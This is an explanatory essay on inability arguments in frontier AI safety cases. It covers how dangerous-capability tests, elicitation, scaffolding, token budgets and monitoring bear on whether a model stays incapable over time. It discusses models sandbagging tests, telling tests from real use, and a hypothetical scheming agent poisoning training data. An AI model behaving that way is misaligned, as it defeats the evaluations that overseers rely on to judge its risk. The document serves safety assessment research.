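# Inability arguments in AI safety cases and the capability gains that come after testing

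## What an inability argument claims and how later improvements can break it

An inability argument is a case that an artificial intelligence system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it do so. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, make this argument whenever they report that a new model failed a set of dangerous tasks and release it for that reason, though many do not use the name. The argument can later fail because a test measures a model on one day, with one set of tools, while people go on using the model for months or years and keep finding ways to get more out of it.

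An inability argument normally forms part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has objectives (such as a cap on the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which all of this holds). Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aerospace, carmaking and other industries have since adopted them.

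*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the format to catastrophic risk from AI, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In this version, the developer must show that the probability of a catastrophe stays under some level, such as 0.1%, during a "deployment window", the period for which the system operates under that case. Extending the window requires a new assessment.

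*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* sorts safety arguments into four kinds and predicts that developers will move through them in order as systems grow more powerful. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the claim is that the developer's restrictions, such as monitoring or isolation, would stop a system that could otherwise cause one. In a trustworthiness argument, it is that the system would behave well despite being able to do great harm. In a deference argument, it is that a credible AI adviser vouches for the system. The paper illustrates inability with a robber who will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. The example also shows how an inability argument can fail later, since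 infants gain abilities as they grow and an AI system may gain them after testing.

### The five subclaims

The evidence for inability comes from dangerous capability evaluations. A "red team" of testers lists ways the system, or someone using it, could cause a disaster if no restrictions applied. One example in the paper is a system that survives and copies itself across the internet, earning money until it has enough to be dangerous. Testing this directly would be unsafe, so the testers choose a proxy task, a safe task that a system would have to be able to do if it could do the dangerous one. Here the proxy is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, using a web browser and no human help. The reasoning is that a system that cannot do this cannot support itself online. The developer must then defend five subclaims.

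Subclaim 1 is that the proxy is valid. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. The inference fails if the system can do the dangerous task by a route the testers did not foresee, such as earning money without using Mechanical Turk.

Subclaim 2 is that the system fails the proxy task even after the testers fine-tune it (train it further) on that task. Just asking the model to do the task is too weak a test, because careful prompting can greatly improve performance and a more advanced model might deliberately underperform ("sandbag"). So the testers do the task themselves, record what they did and train the model on the recordings.

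Subclaim 3 is that this training brings out whatever ability is there. It may fail to do so if the model can do the task by a method that the recordings do not show, if the training goes wrong, if the examples are too few or too alike, or if a sufficiently advanced system resists the training. Clymer and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind the method are poorly understood. They put even less weight on a failure under reinforcement learning, because it strengthens behaviour that already earns a reward and so cannot teach the task to a model that never succeeds by chance.

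The remaining two subclaims extend the argument to the period after testing. Subclaim 4 is that the system stays incapable throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it. A model that keeps training on its conversations might, after hundreds of exchanges with biology professors, infer weapon-making steps that it did not know before. Someone with a copy of the model might also train it on data chosen to create the missing ability.

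Real cases have been vague on this point. Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan, retry and work in steps). They judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They also pointed out that the developer is working to add some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because they make for a better product. They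 wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), drafts a case for a fictional robotics company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for its products. The claim holds for three months and only for a stated model version, scaffolding and set of agent permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it until it has passed the tests again. This deals well with updates. But the agent may also become more effective simply by accumulating context and growing familiar with the code and its reviewers, which the paper records as a source of doubt. Such a gain changes no setting, so it doesn't trigger a retest.

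Subclaim 5 is that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users, and with the AI itself, at finding ways to cause harm. A red team will miss some strategies, and Clymer and colleagues say it will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task. They cite chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as a technique that substantially improved what language models could do, and they expect more like it. The developer therefore has to argue that the red team comes close enough to the likely attackers that the strategies it misses don't matter. This requires working out who those attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they are. For strategies that the AI might devise, the paper suggests testing its ability to plan.

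### Two remedies

The paper offers two answers to later improvement. The first is a large margin of safety, the distance between a model's measured ability and the level at which it becomes dangerous. If the model completely fails a dangerous task, developers learn that it is below that level but not how far below, so they also need to test it on components of the task and on easier versions of it. The paper describes a series of increasingly difficult tasks that ends with an autonomous cyberattack in the wild. If the model can get no further than the second task, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that task and the attack. In the Mechanical Turk example, an easier version might be to complete the registration form after a person has supplied a working email address and phone number. Developers can also forecast ability, for instance from the amount of computation used in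 training, and check that the predicted ability is well below the dangerous level.

The other answer is to monitor progress and withdraw the model if new scaffolding or new knowledge brings it close to a dangerous level of capability. This works only if the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are secure, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model after the developer withdraws it. Even with secure weights, monitoring can miss some improvements because, as the *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) observes, some people have reasons to keep theirs secret.

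A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up this second remedy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. The developer loses the ability to monitor how people use the model as well as the ability to withdraw it. A single skilled team can also modify the model and publish the result for people who could not have done the work themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. They favour releasing in stages where risk is uncertain. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted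 security partners and then to a wider group, and published the weights last, so it could have stopped at any point before that final stage.

Open release also means the deployment window has no end. A company can retire a model after a year if it serves the model from its own computers, but people can keep using published weights for as long as they want. The margin therefore has to cover every improvement anyone will ever apply.

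Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to basing a safety case on the moment of deployment. In older industries, the case covers a system from design to decommissioning, and an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made along the way, with tests as one check among several. This criticism is partly unfair to Clymer and colleagues, who do ask auditors to keep monitoring and to revoke approval when a case stops holding. But it applies more strongly to inability arguments than to the others, because usually nothing in the model's design keeps it from gaining the dangerous ability; it just hasn't done so yet. The main exception is filtering hazardous material out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues count among the most durable defences for open models, though even a filtered model can use dangerous information that a search tool gives it.

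### A condition for the whole window

None of these papers writes the problem as a formula, but a shorthand introduced here helps to keep its parts separate. Let *c* be the model's measured ability in some domain, such as hacking. Let *u* be the ability that the testers missed although methods known at the time would have brought it out. Let *g(T)* be the gain that later improvements add by the end of a window of length *T*. The inability argument holds for the whole window only if

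$$c + u + g(T) < \text{threshold}$$

or, put differently, if the margin of safety is larger than *u* and *g(T)* together. Take an invented scale on which the threshold is 100, measured ability is 60 and the testers missed 15. If improvements add 15 in a year, the total is 90 and the argument holds. If they add 30 over two years, the total is 105 and it fails, although nobody has retrained the model.

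Adding the terms is a simplification, because it assumes one scale for everything and the terms can overlap. For example, a scaffold invented after testing may only release ability that the testers missed. All of the terms are also estimates, so a safety case needs the chance of crossing the threshold to be small, which is stricter than needing the best guess to fall below it. The condition also assumes that subclaim 1 is true, since *c* measures the wrong thing if the proxy is bad.

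The terms *u* and *g(T)* are separate because no single kind of evidence can settle both. Tests give a lower bound on ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. The missed ability *u* is the gap between that bound and the model's actual present ability. Developers can reduce uncertainty about *u* now by giving the model better tools, fine-tuning it harder or having a second team test it, to see whether the score changes. They also have to report what they tried because, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a claim about ability that omits this describes only a test configuration. The missed ability also includes anything the model hides by deliberately underperforming, which has become a more practical worry now that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models can tell a test from real use.

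No test can measure *g(T)* on the day of release, because some of the methods that will produce it do not exist yet. The evidence has to come from past gains and forecasts, with monitoring to detect when the forecasts are wrong. More testing reduces *u* but does not change *g(T)*, so a developer that tests thoroughly also needs to set an end date. A shorter window reduces *g(T)*, though it does not address abilities the model had from the start.

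### How far the argument can go

Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of arguments from dangerous capability evaluations as "strong", meaning that such an argument could bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level without help from any other. An argument can reach that strength only if the model falls far short of dangerous capability. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model so limited that no plausible scaffolding would make it dangerous. They rate scalability as "weak". The argument stops working at about the point where systems become most useful, because a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the abilities the tests look for, including the ability to earn enough money online to cover its own costs.

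Buhl and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2024. They thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but they listed how to account for enhancements after deployment as an open question. Their illustrative sketch includes a buffer that allows for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus some further training. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. In the notation above, this sets *T* at one year for scaffolding and prompting and leaves the size of *g(T)* to be filled in. They expected that inability arguments would not remain central in the long run, because systems would eventually cross the thresholds and developers would have to show that the dangerous abilities would not lead to harm.

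Later capability gains would remain a problem even if inability arguments were no longer central to safety cases. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* predicts that the arguments that follow will still rest on some claims about what a system cannot do. For example, a control argument has to show that neither the system nor its users can get around the developer's restrictions, and better scaffolding can undermine that claim in the same way.

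## How to lay out the case: the cyber template and other drafts involving the UK AI Safety Institute

In November 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a layout for an inability argument. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Their *Safety case template for frontier AI* covers hacking, because researchers understand fairly well how people attack computer systems. The developer has to supply the tasks, pass marks and results for its own system.

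The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which draws the case as a tree. A claim is a statement about the system or the world. An argument links a claim to the narrower claims below it, usually by splitting the claim into parts or replacing it with a similar claim that can be tested. Each argument rests on an assumption (for instance, that the parts cover the whole), which the template places beside the argument as a "side-claim". Evidence, such as test results or an outside review, sits at the bottom of the tree. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. Each item has a code. C2.1 is a claim on the second level, C2.x is a side-claim there, E2.1 is a piece of evidence and D2.1 is a defeater.

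### From the objective to a test score

The tree starts from the objective that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on this because they think nobody can yet turn test results into a reliable probability of harm. They then follow the branch for claim C1.1, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

C1.1 splits into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen so far. A developer can list the conventional attacks that matter and test for them. Claim C2.1 is that the system would not help anyone carry out these conventional attacks "in any realistic setting", even without safeguards. The definition of a realistic setting includes the fine-tuning, scaffolding and computing budget that people typically use, so the claim covers enhanced versions of the model. The definition leaves unclear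 whether the claim also covers enhancements that only become typical next year.

The risk models come below C2.1, and each combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The template's example (C3.1) is the claim that the system cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as power or water supply. The non-expert might be a data analyst who knows little about security, while the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks, so the main difference between them is skill. They rank second and third from the bottom among seven types of attacker, with well-resourced states at the top.

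The developer needs to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is less reliable once enhancements are considered, because a model might be useless to an analyst with a chat window but useful to a state that can build its own scaffolding and train the model on private data. Another defeater, D3.1, is that governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know which risk models to include. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

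The next step replaces the risk model with proxy tasks, one set for discovering vulnerabilities (C4.1) and another for exploiting them (C4.2). Both sets consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. These are easy to grade because the player either finds the string or does not. The discovery tasks range from locating a known flaw from a brief description to finding complex new flaws that existing tools would miss.

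To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well people do the tasks without the system. Ideally they would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with only internet search, although volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers. The two defeaters here are that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the system does badly on (D5.1) and that an overall score may hide abilities that matter in combination (D5.2).

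The evaluators then choose how to run the tasks. They can give people the system as a chat assistant and measure how much it helps, or let it work as an agent, either alone or with hints from a person. Testing agents matters because an attacker with some technical skill could build one, and it might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting to the model.

Claim C7.1 is that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on the discovery tasks in automated tests with human oversight. Read literally, a system that exactly matched an apprentice would pass, even though C3.1 is meant to rule out apprentice-level performance, so the worked example has no margin of safety.

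### Where later gains enter

The score is informative only if the evaluators got the best out of the system, which is side-claim C7.x. The template lists two ways this could fail. The evaluators might not have tried hard enough, which it calls "prosaic underelicitation" (C8.1 is the claim that this did not happen), or the system might have been sandbagging (C8.2). Side-claim C8.x is that these are the only important ways, which the template assumes without evidence. But improvement after the test is arguably a third way.

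Under C8.1, evaluators must match the "reasonably foreseeable" efforts of the attacker in the risk model, so they must work harder on a model that might help a state than on one that might help a novice. Under the most demanding standard, they give the model tools such as a web browser, add agent scaffolding and fine-tune it. They try these methods on a practice set of tasks, fix whatever went wrong and repeat until they see no spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. This work reduces *u*, the missed ability, but not *g(T)*, the later gain. "Reasonably foreseeable" could be read to cover some of that gain, but the template does not specify how far ahead evaluators must look, and C1.1 has no end date.

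Evidence E8.2 comes closest to dealing with the problem. Evaluators could continuously monitor GitHub, preprint sites and the leaderboards of agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for software engineering and Cybench for hacking, for enhancements that people apply to similar models. They would learn from a jump on a leaderboard that a better scaffold exists, but nothing under C8.1 obliges the developer to rerun the tests with it. The evaluators would also have to work out what a gain in fixing software bugs implies for finding vulnerabilities.

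Two defeaters target this part of the case. D8.1 is the problem, already mentioned, that some people keep their improvements secret. D8.2 is that sophisticated attackers, particularly states, may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of vulnerabilities, and could therefore get more out of fine-tuning. D8.2 also covers a separate doubt, that fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability because the examples do not suit the model. Goemans and colleagues answer both hidden improvements and private data with "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds". If the threshold is low enough, a system that improves in the real world does not necessarily become dangerous.

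They do not give the size of that allowance or a way to calculate it. The AI Security Institute also left thresholds aside in its post about the template, noting that governments had agreed to work on them together. But the size determines whether the case can work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts solve 10% of the tasks unaided and apprentices solve 30%. In an experiment where non-experts use the system as an assistant, an allowance of 15 percentage points puts the pass mark at 15%. An allowance of 25 points puts it at 5%, which is below what non-experts manage unaided, so even a useless system would fail.

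### Monitoring, revision and withdrawal

The template provides for change after release in a different branch, under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks (C2.2). A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it has to show that it could notice them and respond. It must monitor the system, how people use it and the wider threat landscape (E2.1), and have procedures for revising the safety case when circumstances change (E2.2) and for taking the system offline quickly in an emergency (E2.3). Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters. Harm could spread faster than the developer can notice and react, especially with open models (D2.1), and the developer has strong financial reasons not to shut down its product (D2.2).

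These provisions support the claim about novel attacks, not the claim about elicitation. Suppose someone publishes a scaffold eight months after the model's release, and an office worker uses it with the model to break into a water company by a well-known technique. The attack is conventional, so it belongs under C2.1, but a team watching for new kinds of attack might file it as an ordinary break-in. A developer adapting the template could fix this fairly easily by repeating E2.1 to E2.3 under C8.1 and adding a rule for when better scaffolding requires a new test.

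Feakins and colleagues also criticised C2.2 for resting directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. For example, having an emergency procedure does not show that the developer would use it in time. A year earlier, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had sketched some of the missing argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. In their hypothetical version, the developer detects any new type of attack within one day, revises the safety case within five more and takes the system offline within a day after that, for a total of seven days. A further claim is that a novel attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time, on the grounds that no previous one has done more. They doubted parts of this, because attackers sometimes exploit vulnerabilities unnoticed for long periods and executives might not follow the emergency procedure under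 pressure.

### How much confidence the argument can carry

Barrett and colleagues expanded this branch to ask how confident a decision-maker could be in its conclusion. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers check the logic of a case, then look for defeaters, then weigh the doubts that remain. Probabilities can be attached to the lowest claims and carried up the tree.

The seven-day claim depends on seven components: three pieces of evidence and four side-claims. If the components are independent and all of them are necessary, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidences in each. With illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for how well the evidence supports the three lower claims, and further doubts about the side-claims, the result was about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up all the doubts and subtracts the total from one, gave zero. To reach 95%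 for the whole, each component would need

$$p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

or 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard to achieve for claims about how people and companies will behave, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

This calculation concerns monitoring and withdrawal, so it does not measure confidence in the elicitation claims. It is also harsh. It treats the components as independent, though the same staff and budget may serve detection, revision and shutdown. Splitting one step into three also lowers the score, which penalizes careful writers. Assurance 2.0's creators advise using such numbers for comparison, not as absolute values. Still, the arithmetic shows that a long chain of necessary claims can tolerate little doubt.

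Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each of the template's defeaters was to hold. They prompted 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts from fields such as economics and regulation, and let them revise their answers for up to five rounds.

| Defeater | Doubt | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| D2.1 | Harm may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| D2.2 | Developers have reasons not to shut down | 67% |
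| D3.1 | Serious attack methods may stay secret | 69% |
| D5.1 | Evaluators may choose tasks under pressure | 66% |
| D5.2 | Overall scores may miss real abilities | 68% |
| D8.1 | Some enhancements are hidden from evaluators | 62% |
| D8.2 | Attackers may have better training data | 73% |
| D8.3 | A scheming model may get around fine-tuning | 19% |

These estimates deserve little weight. Seven of the eight fall between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs of the same question varied by 4 to 7 points, so the panel hardly ranked the doubts. The researchers had checked the method on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, and it did well, but D8.1 is not that kind of forecast. Some people certainly hide their enhancements, and the important question is how much those enhancements add.

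A rule in Assurance 2.0 is more useful here than the percentages. Every claim above a defeater, up to the top-level claim, counts as unsupported until someone refutes the defeater or the developer accepts it as a minor remaining doubt. By that standard, a developer cannot answer D8.1 and D8.2 just by promising conservative thresholds. The developer has to state how conservative the thresholds are and why that is enough, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues want some reviewers to come from outside the company, because people who write a case for their own product tend to look for evidence that it is safe. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

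### A case for the whole life of the system

Feakins and colleagues object to basing a safety case on the moment of deployment, and their objection also applies to the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues did say they wrote the template to inform deployment decisions, but the objection matters particularly for later capability gains, because a case written for release day makes nobody responsible for keeping it true. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, a running record of each hazard that can also be used to assign the work of reducing it. Their own outline of a safety case includes controls for each hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards. If a developer entered "better scaffolding appears" in such a log, someone would be responsible for acting on it, but that person would still need an estimate of how large the improvement might be.

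The institute became more guarded about what such cases could achieve. In August 2024 it wrote that arguments from capability tests were sufficient for certain severe risks from existing models, such as irreversible loss of human control. In February 2025 Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody could yet produce "full and correct safety cases". They listed open questions, including how far to rely on capability tests and whether testers were eliciting abilities properly. In 2025 the institute's researchers helped to write several drafts, including a control case, a case for safeguards against misuse and an alignment case based on debate between AI systems.

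Unlike the cyber template, an earlier draft gives its claim an end date. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. The work came mainly from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, but Tomek Korbak, an institute co-author of the cyber template, also contributed. One of its arguments, "harm inability", is that even if the system schemed, it could not cause catastrophic harm, with or without restrictions.

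The example is an agent that prepares training data inside an AI company and could poison that data so that a customer's model later sends payments to the wrong account. The imagined developer fine-tunes the underlying model on a random half of the dangerous capability tests, tests it on the other half, and checks that the model probably can't resist the fine-tuning. The model passes many of the dangerous capability tests. When the developer then simulates the deployment and instructs the agent to carry out the attack, the agent succeeds about half the time, so the inability argument fails.

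The example then falls back on control measures, with honeypot tests (fake opportunities to misbehave) as further support. The final claim is that the agent poses no unacceptable risk "within its 1 year lifetime". This assumes, among other things, that the agent's abilities will not increase significantly during deployment. The outline omits evidence throughout, so the year is an unjustified placeholder. However, Balesni and colleagues suggest a possible basis for justifying such a period. If testers cannot bring out performance close to the system's ceiling, they may extrapolate to it from the test results, using the record of how elicitation techniques have improved over time.

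## How to measure and forecast gains made after testing

Balesni and colleagues' idea of extrapolating from past elicitation techniques requires a way to compare those techniques. If one adds 10 points to a mathematics score and another adds 10 points to a coding score, the two gains may not be equally large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures an improvement by how much more computation ("compute") a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement.

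### Compute-equivalent gain

To measure the gain from an enhancement, evaluators first test a model trained with compute *C*, both without the enhancement and with it. They then estimate *C′*, the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score. The gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well on that test as a model without the enhancement trained with five times the compute.

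Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. Those results often gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion on mathematical word problems when it wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a trained "verifier" chose among them. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26-fold.

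They sorted enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each, with their estimates.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Same |
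| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that rates 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard mathematics | About 10% | Same |

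Most of the gains they estimated were above 5 and some were above 20, while the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. 0.1% of that is $50,000, so many more people can afford to enhance a frontier model than to train one.

An invented example shows how the unit works. Suppose that a score rises by 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute and that a new scaffold adds 9 points. The gain is

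$$10^{9/12} \approx 5.6$$

Suppose a second technique is worth a factor of 5 by itself. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is a factor of about 28, or 17 points on the test. If they overlap fully because both techniques correct the same mistakes, the combined gain stays at 5.6, or 9 points. A 15-point allowance for later improvement would cover the second case but not the first. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as developers combine more techniques, but they found too few studies that measured techniques both separately and together.

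The result also depends heavily on how much extra training helps. If the score rose by only 3 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 9 points would count as a gain of 1,000, even though the scaffold would be no more powerful than before. This happened with Minerva, the model behind the last row of the table. Fitting a line to its results gave a gain from fine-tuning of 1,700 on a hard set of mathematics problems and 5 on an easier set. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the figure for the hard set rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

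A gain may not carry over to another model either. Chain-of-thought prompting tends to help larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, so a gain measured on last year's model may understate the gain on this year's. Published gains may also be too high, since researchers like to test a new technique where it does well. For agents that browse the web or run code, the gain often can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of training, because no amount of training would let a bare model do those things. This is a problem for safety cases, where agents are usually the main concern. It makes more sense to compare one agent scaffold with another.

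Davidson and colleagues advised developers to test with the best enhancements available and to leave a safety buffer, for instance by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a dangerous task. They thought a smaller buffer might be enough if the developer watches how customers use the model and can block a risky enhancement.

### Who builds the scaffold, and how much it adds

A model tested today may run next year inside a scaffold written by a much stronger model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this. The researchers gave a "builder" model 195 labelled questions and asked it to write software that would help a weaker "target" model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer more questions like them. The target's weights stayed the same. The questions came from four tests of theory of mind, which ask what the people in a story believe or want. The researchers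 then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 on its own, 0.76 on average with a scaffold and 0.91 with the best one. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 without a scaffold, so a good scaffold raised the score more than a bigger model did. The gain also depended on which model built the scaffold. On OpenAI's Codex platform, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 from scaffolds it built for itself and 0.31 on average from those built by other models. On Cursor, the gains were 0.22 and 0.27, but the other builders there included a weak model, Grok-0.1, whose scaffolds added only 0.08. Scaffolds by GPT-5.5, the best builder, added 0.39 across both platforms. Scaffolds also improved when the builder thought longer. With those built by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.71 when Opus worked at low effort and 0.86 when it worked at the highest setting.

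Testers making an inability argument can't find the limit of a model's capabilities by letting it improve its own scaffold. On Codex, that method would have missed almost half of the average gain from other scaffold builders. Testers can use the strongest builder available now, but next year's may be better.

However, much of the improvement came from code that answered the questions without using the target model. In GPT-5.5's three Codex runs, code or fixed rules determined between 78% and 99% of the answers. The score therefore partly measures the builder's ability to find patterns in the questions, and breaking into an unfamiliar network probably offers fewer such patterns. The result also matters less because an attacker with a model strong enough to write an excellent hacking scaffold could use that model for the attack instead of the old one. The old model matters mainly if the strong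 one refuses to attack but will help with innocent-looking parts of a scaffold, and the attacker has an open model to put inside it.

With the same five builders on Cursor, the stronger target, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained 0.11 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.26. Gemini's score fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test. Its average gain was smaller partly because it began at 0.98 on one of the tests and had almost no room to improve there.

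Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found that elaborate scaffolds did little for strong agents, even on tasks with plenty of room for improvement. They used Kaggle machine-learning competitions and gave every system the same underlying model, hardware and 24-hour limit. The largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code directly instead of replying in a chat. After that, no search strategy or team of agents gave a statistically significant improvement. Some additions seem to have made results worse. On 14 tasks, a single agent earned a medal 56% of the time, compared with 33% for three agents that shared a machine and could message one another.

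Brilliantov and colleagues then compared their simple agent with four published scaffolds designed for this kind of work. With the model GLM 5.2, the simple agent won medals in 62.5% of competitions and the best of the four in 47.1%. An elaborate scaffold did better on average only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They acknowledge that they may have tuned their own agent more carefully than its rivals, so it is safer to claim no difference than to rely on the exact gap.

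METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its staff normally use two general scaffolds, and they found that the companies' own products did not do better. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about half, as chance would give. With GPT-5, Codex won in only 14.5%.

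These results are reassuring for a developer that tested its model as a coding agent, because the measured ability *c* already includes the largest gain, but less so for one that tested it only in a chat window. They also concern existing scaffolds designed for general engineering work. In hacking, a specialised scaffold still helped. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for possible attack paths in software and another tries to exploit them. It succeeded on 59.3% of its test cases, compared with 46.3% for the general-purpose Codex under the same limit on tokens (the words or pieces of words a model reads and writes). The system's own developers made the comparison, but a 13-point difference in a dangerous domain is still a good reason not to set the allowance for scaffolding at zero based on Kaggle results.

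### Larger budgets

Attackers can also improve a model's results by letting it work for longer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this in several domains. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual, let them submit answers repeatedly and summarised earlier work when it no longer fitted in the model's memory. Moving from a typical token budget to the largest one raised scores by an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Scores rose by 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, and a medical test.

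The gain in software is small partly because the comparison started from a large budget, as testers already allow up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. When AISI staff raised the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million, performance on two software tests rose by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Consistent with this, METR saw almost no change when it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million.

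All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on capture-the-flag hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' time horizon on such tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at an 80% success rate. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the upper figure is an extrapolation. Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones, so past gains from extra tokens may understate future ones.

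Extra budget seems to help most where an agent can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised scores by 15.5 points when researchers told models whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 points when they did not. An attacker's agent gets this feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or fails. Defenders may benefit less from extra budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget improved results on the hacking benchmark Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive investigations.

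In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The non-expert in the cyber template has up to $1,000, enough for about a hundred average attempts. If testers stop at 2 million tokens, anything more the model could have done with 50 million counts toward the missed ability *u*, because no one has to invent anything new to reach it.

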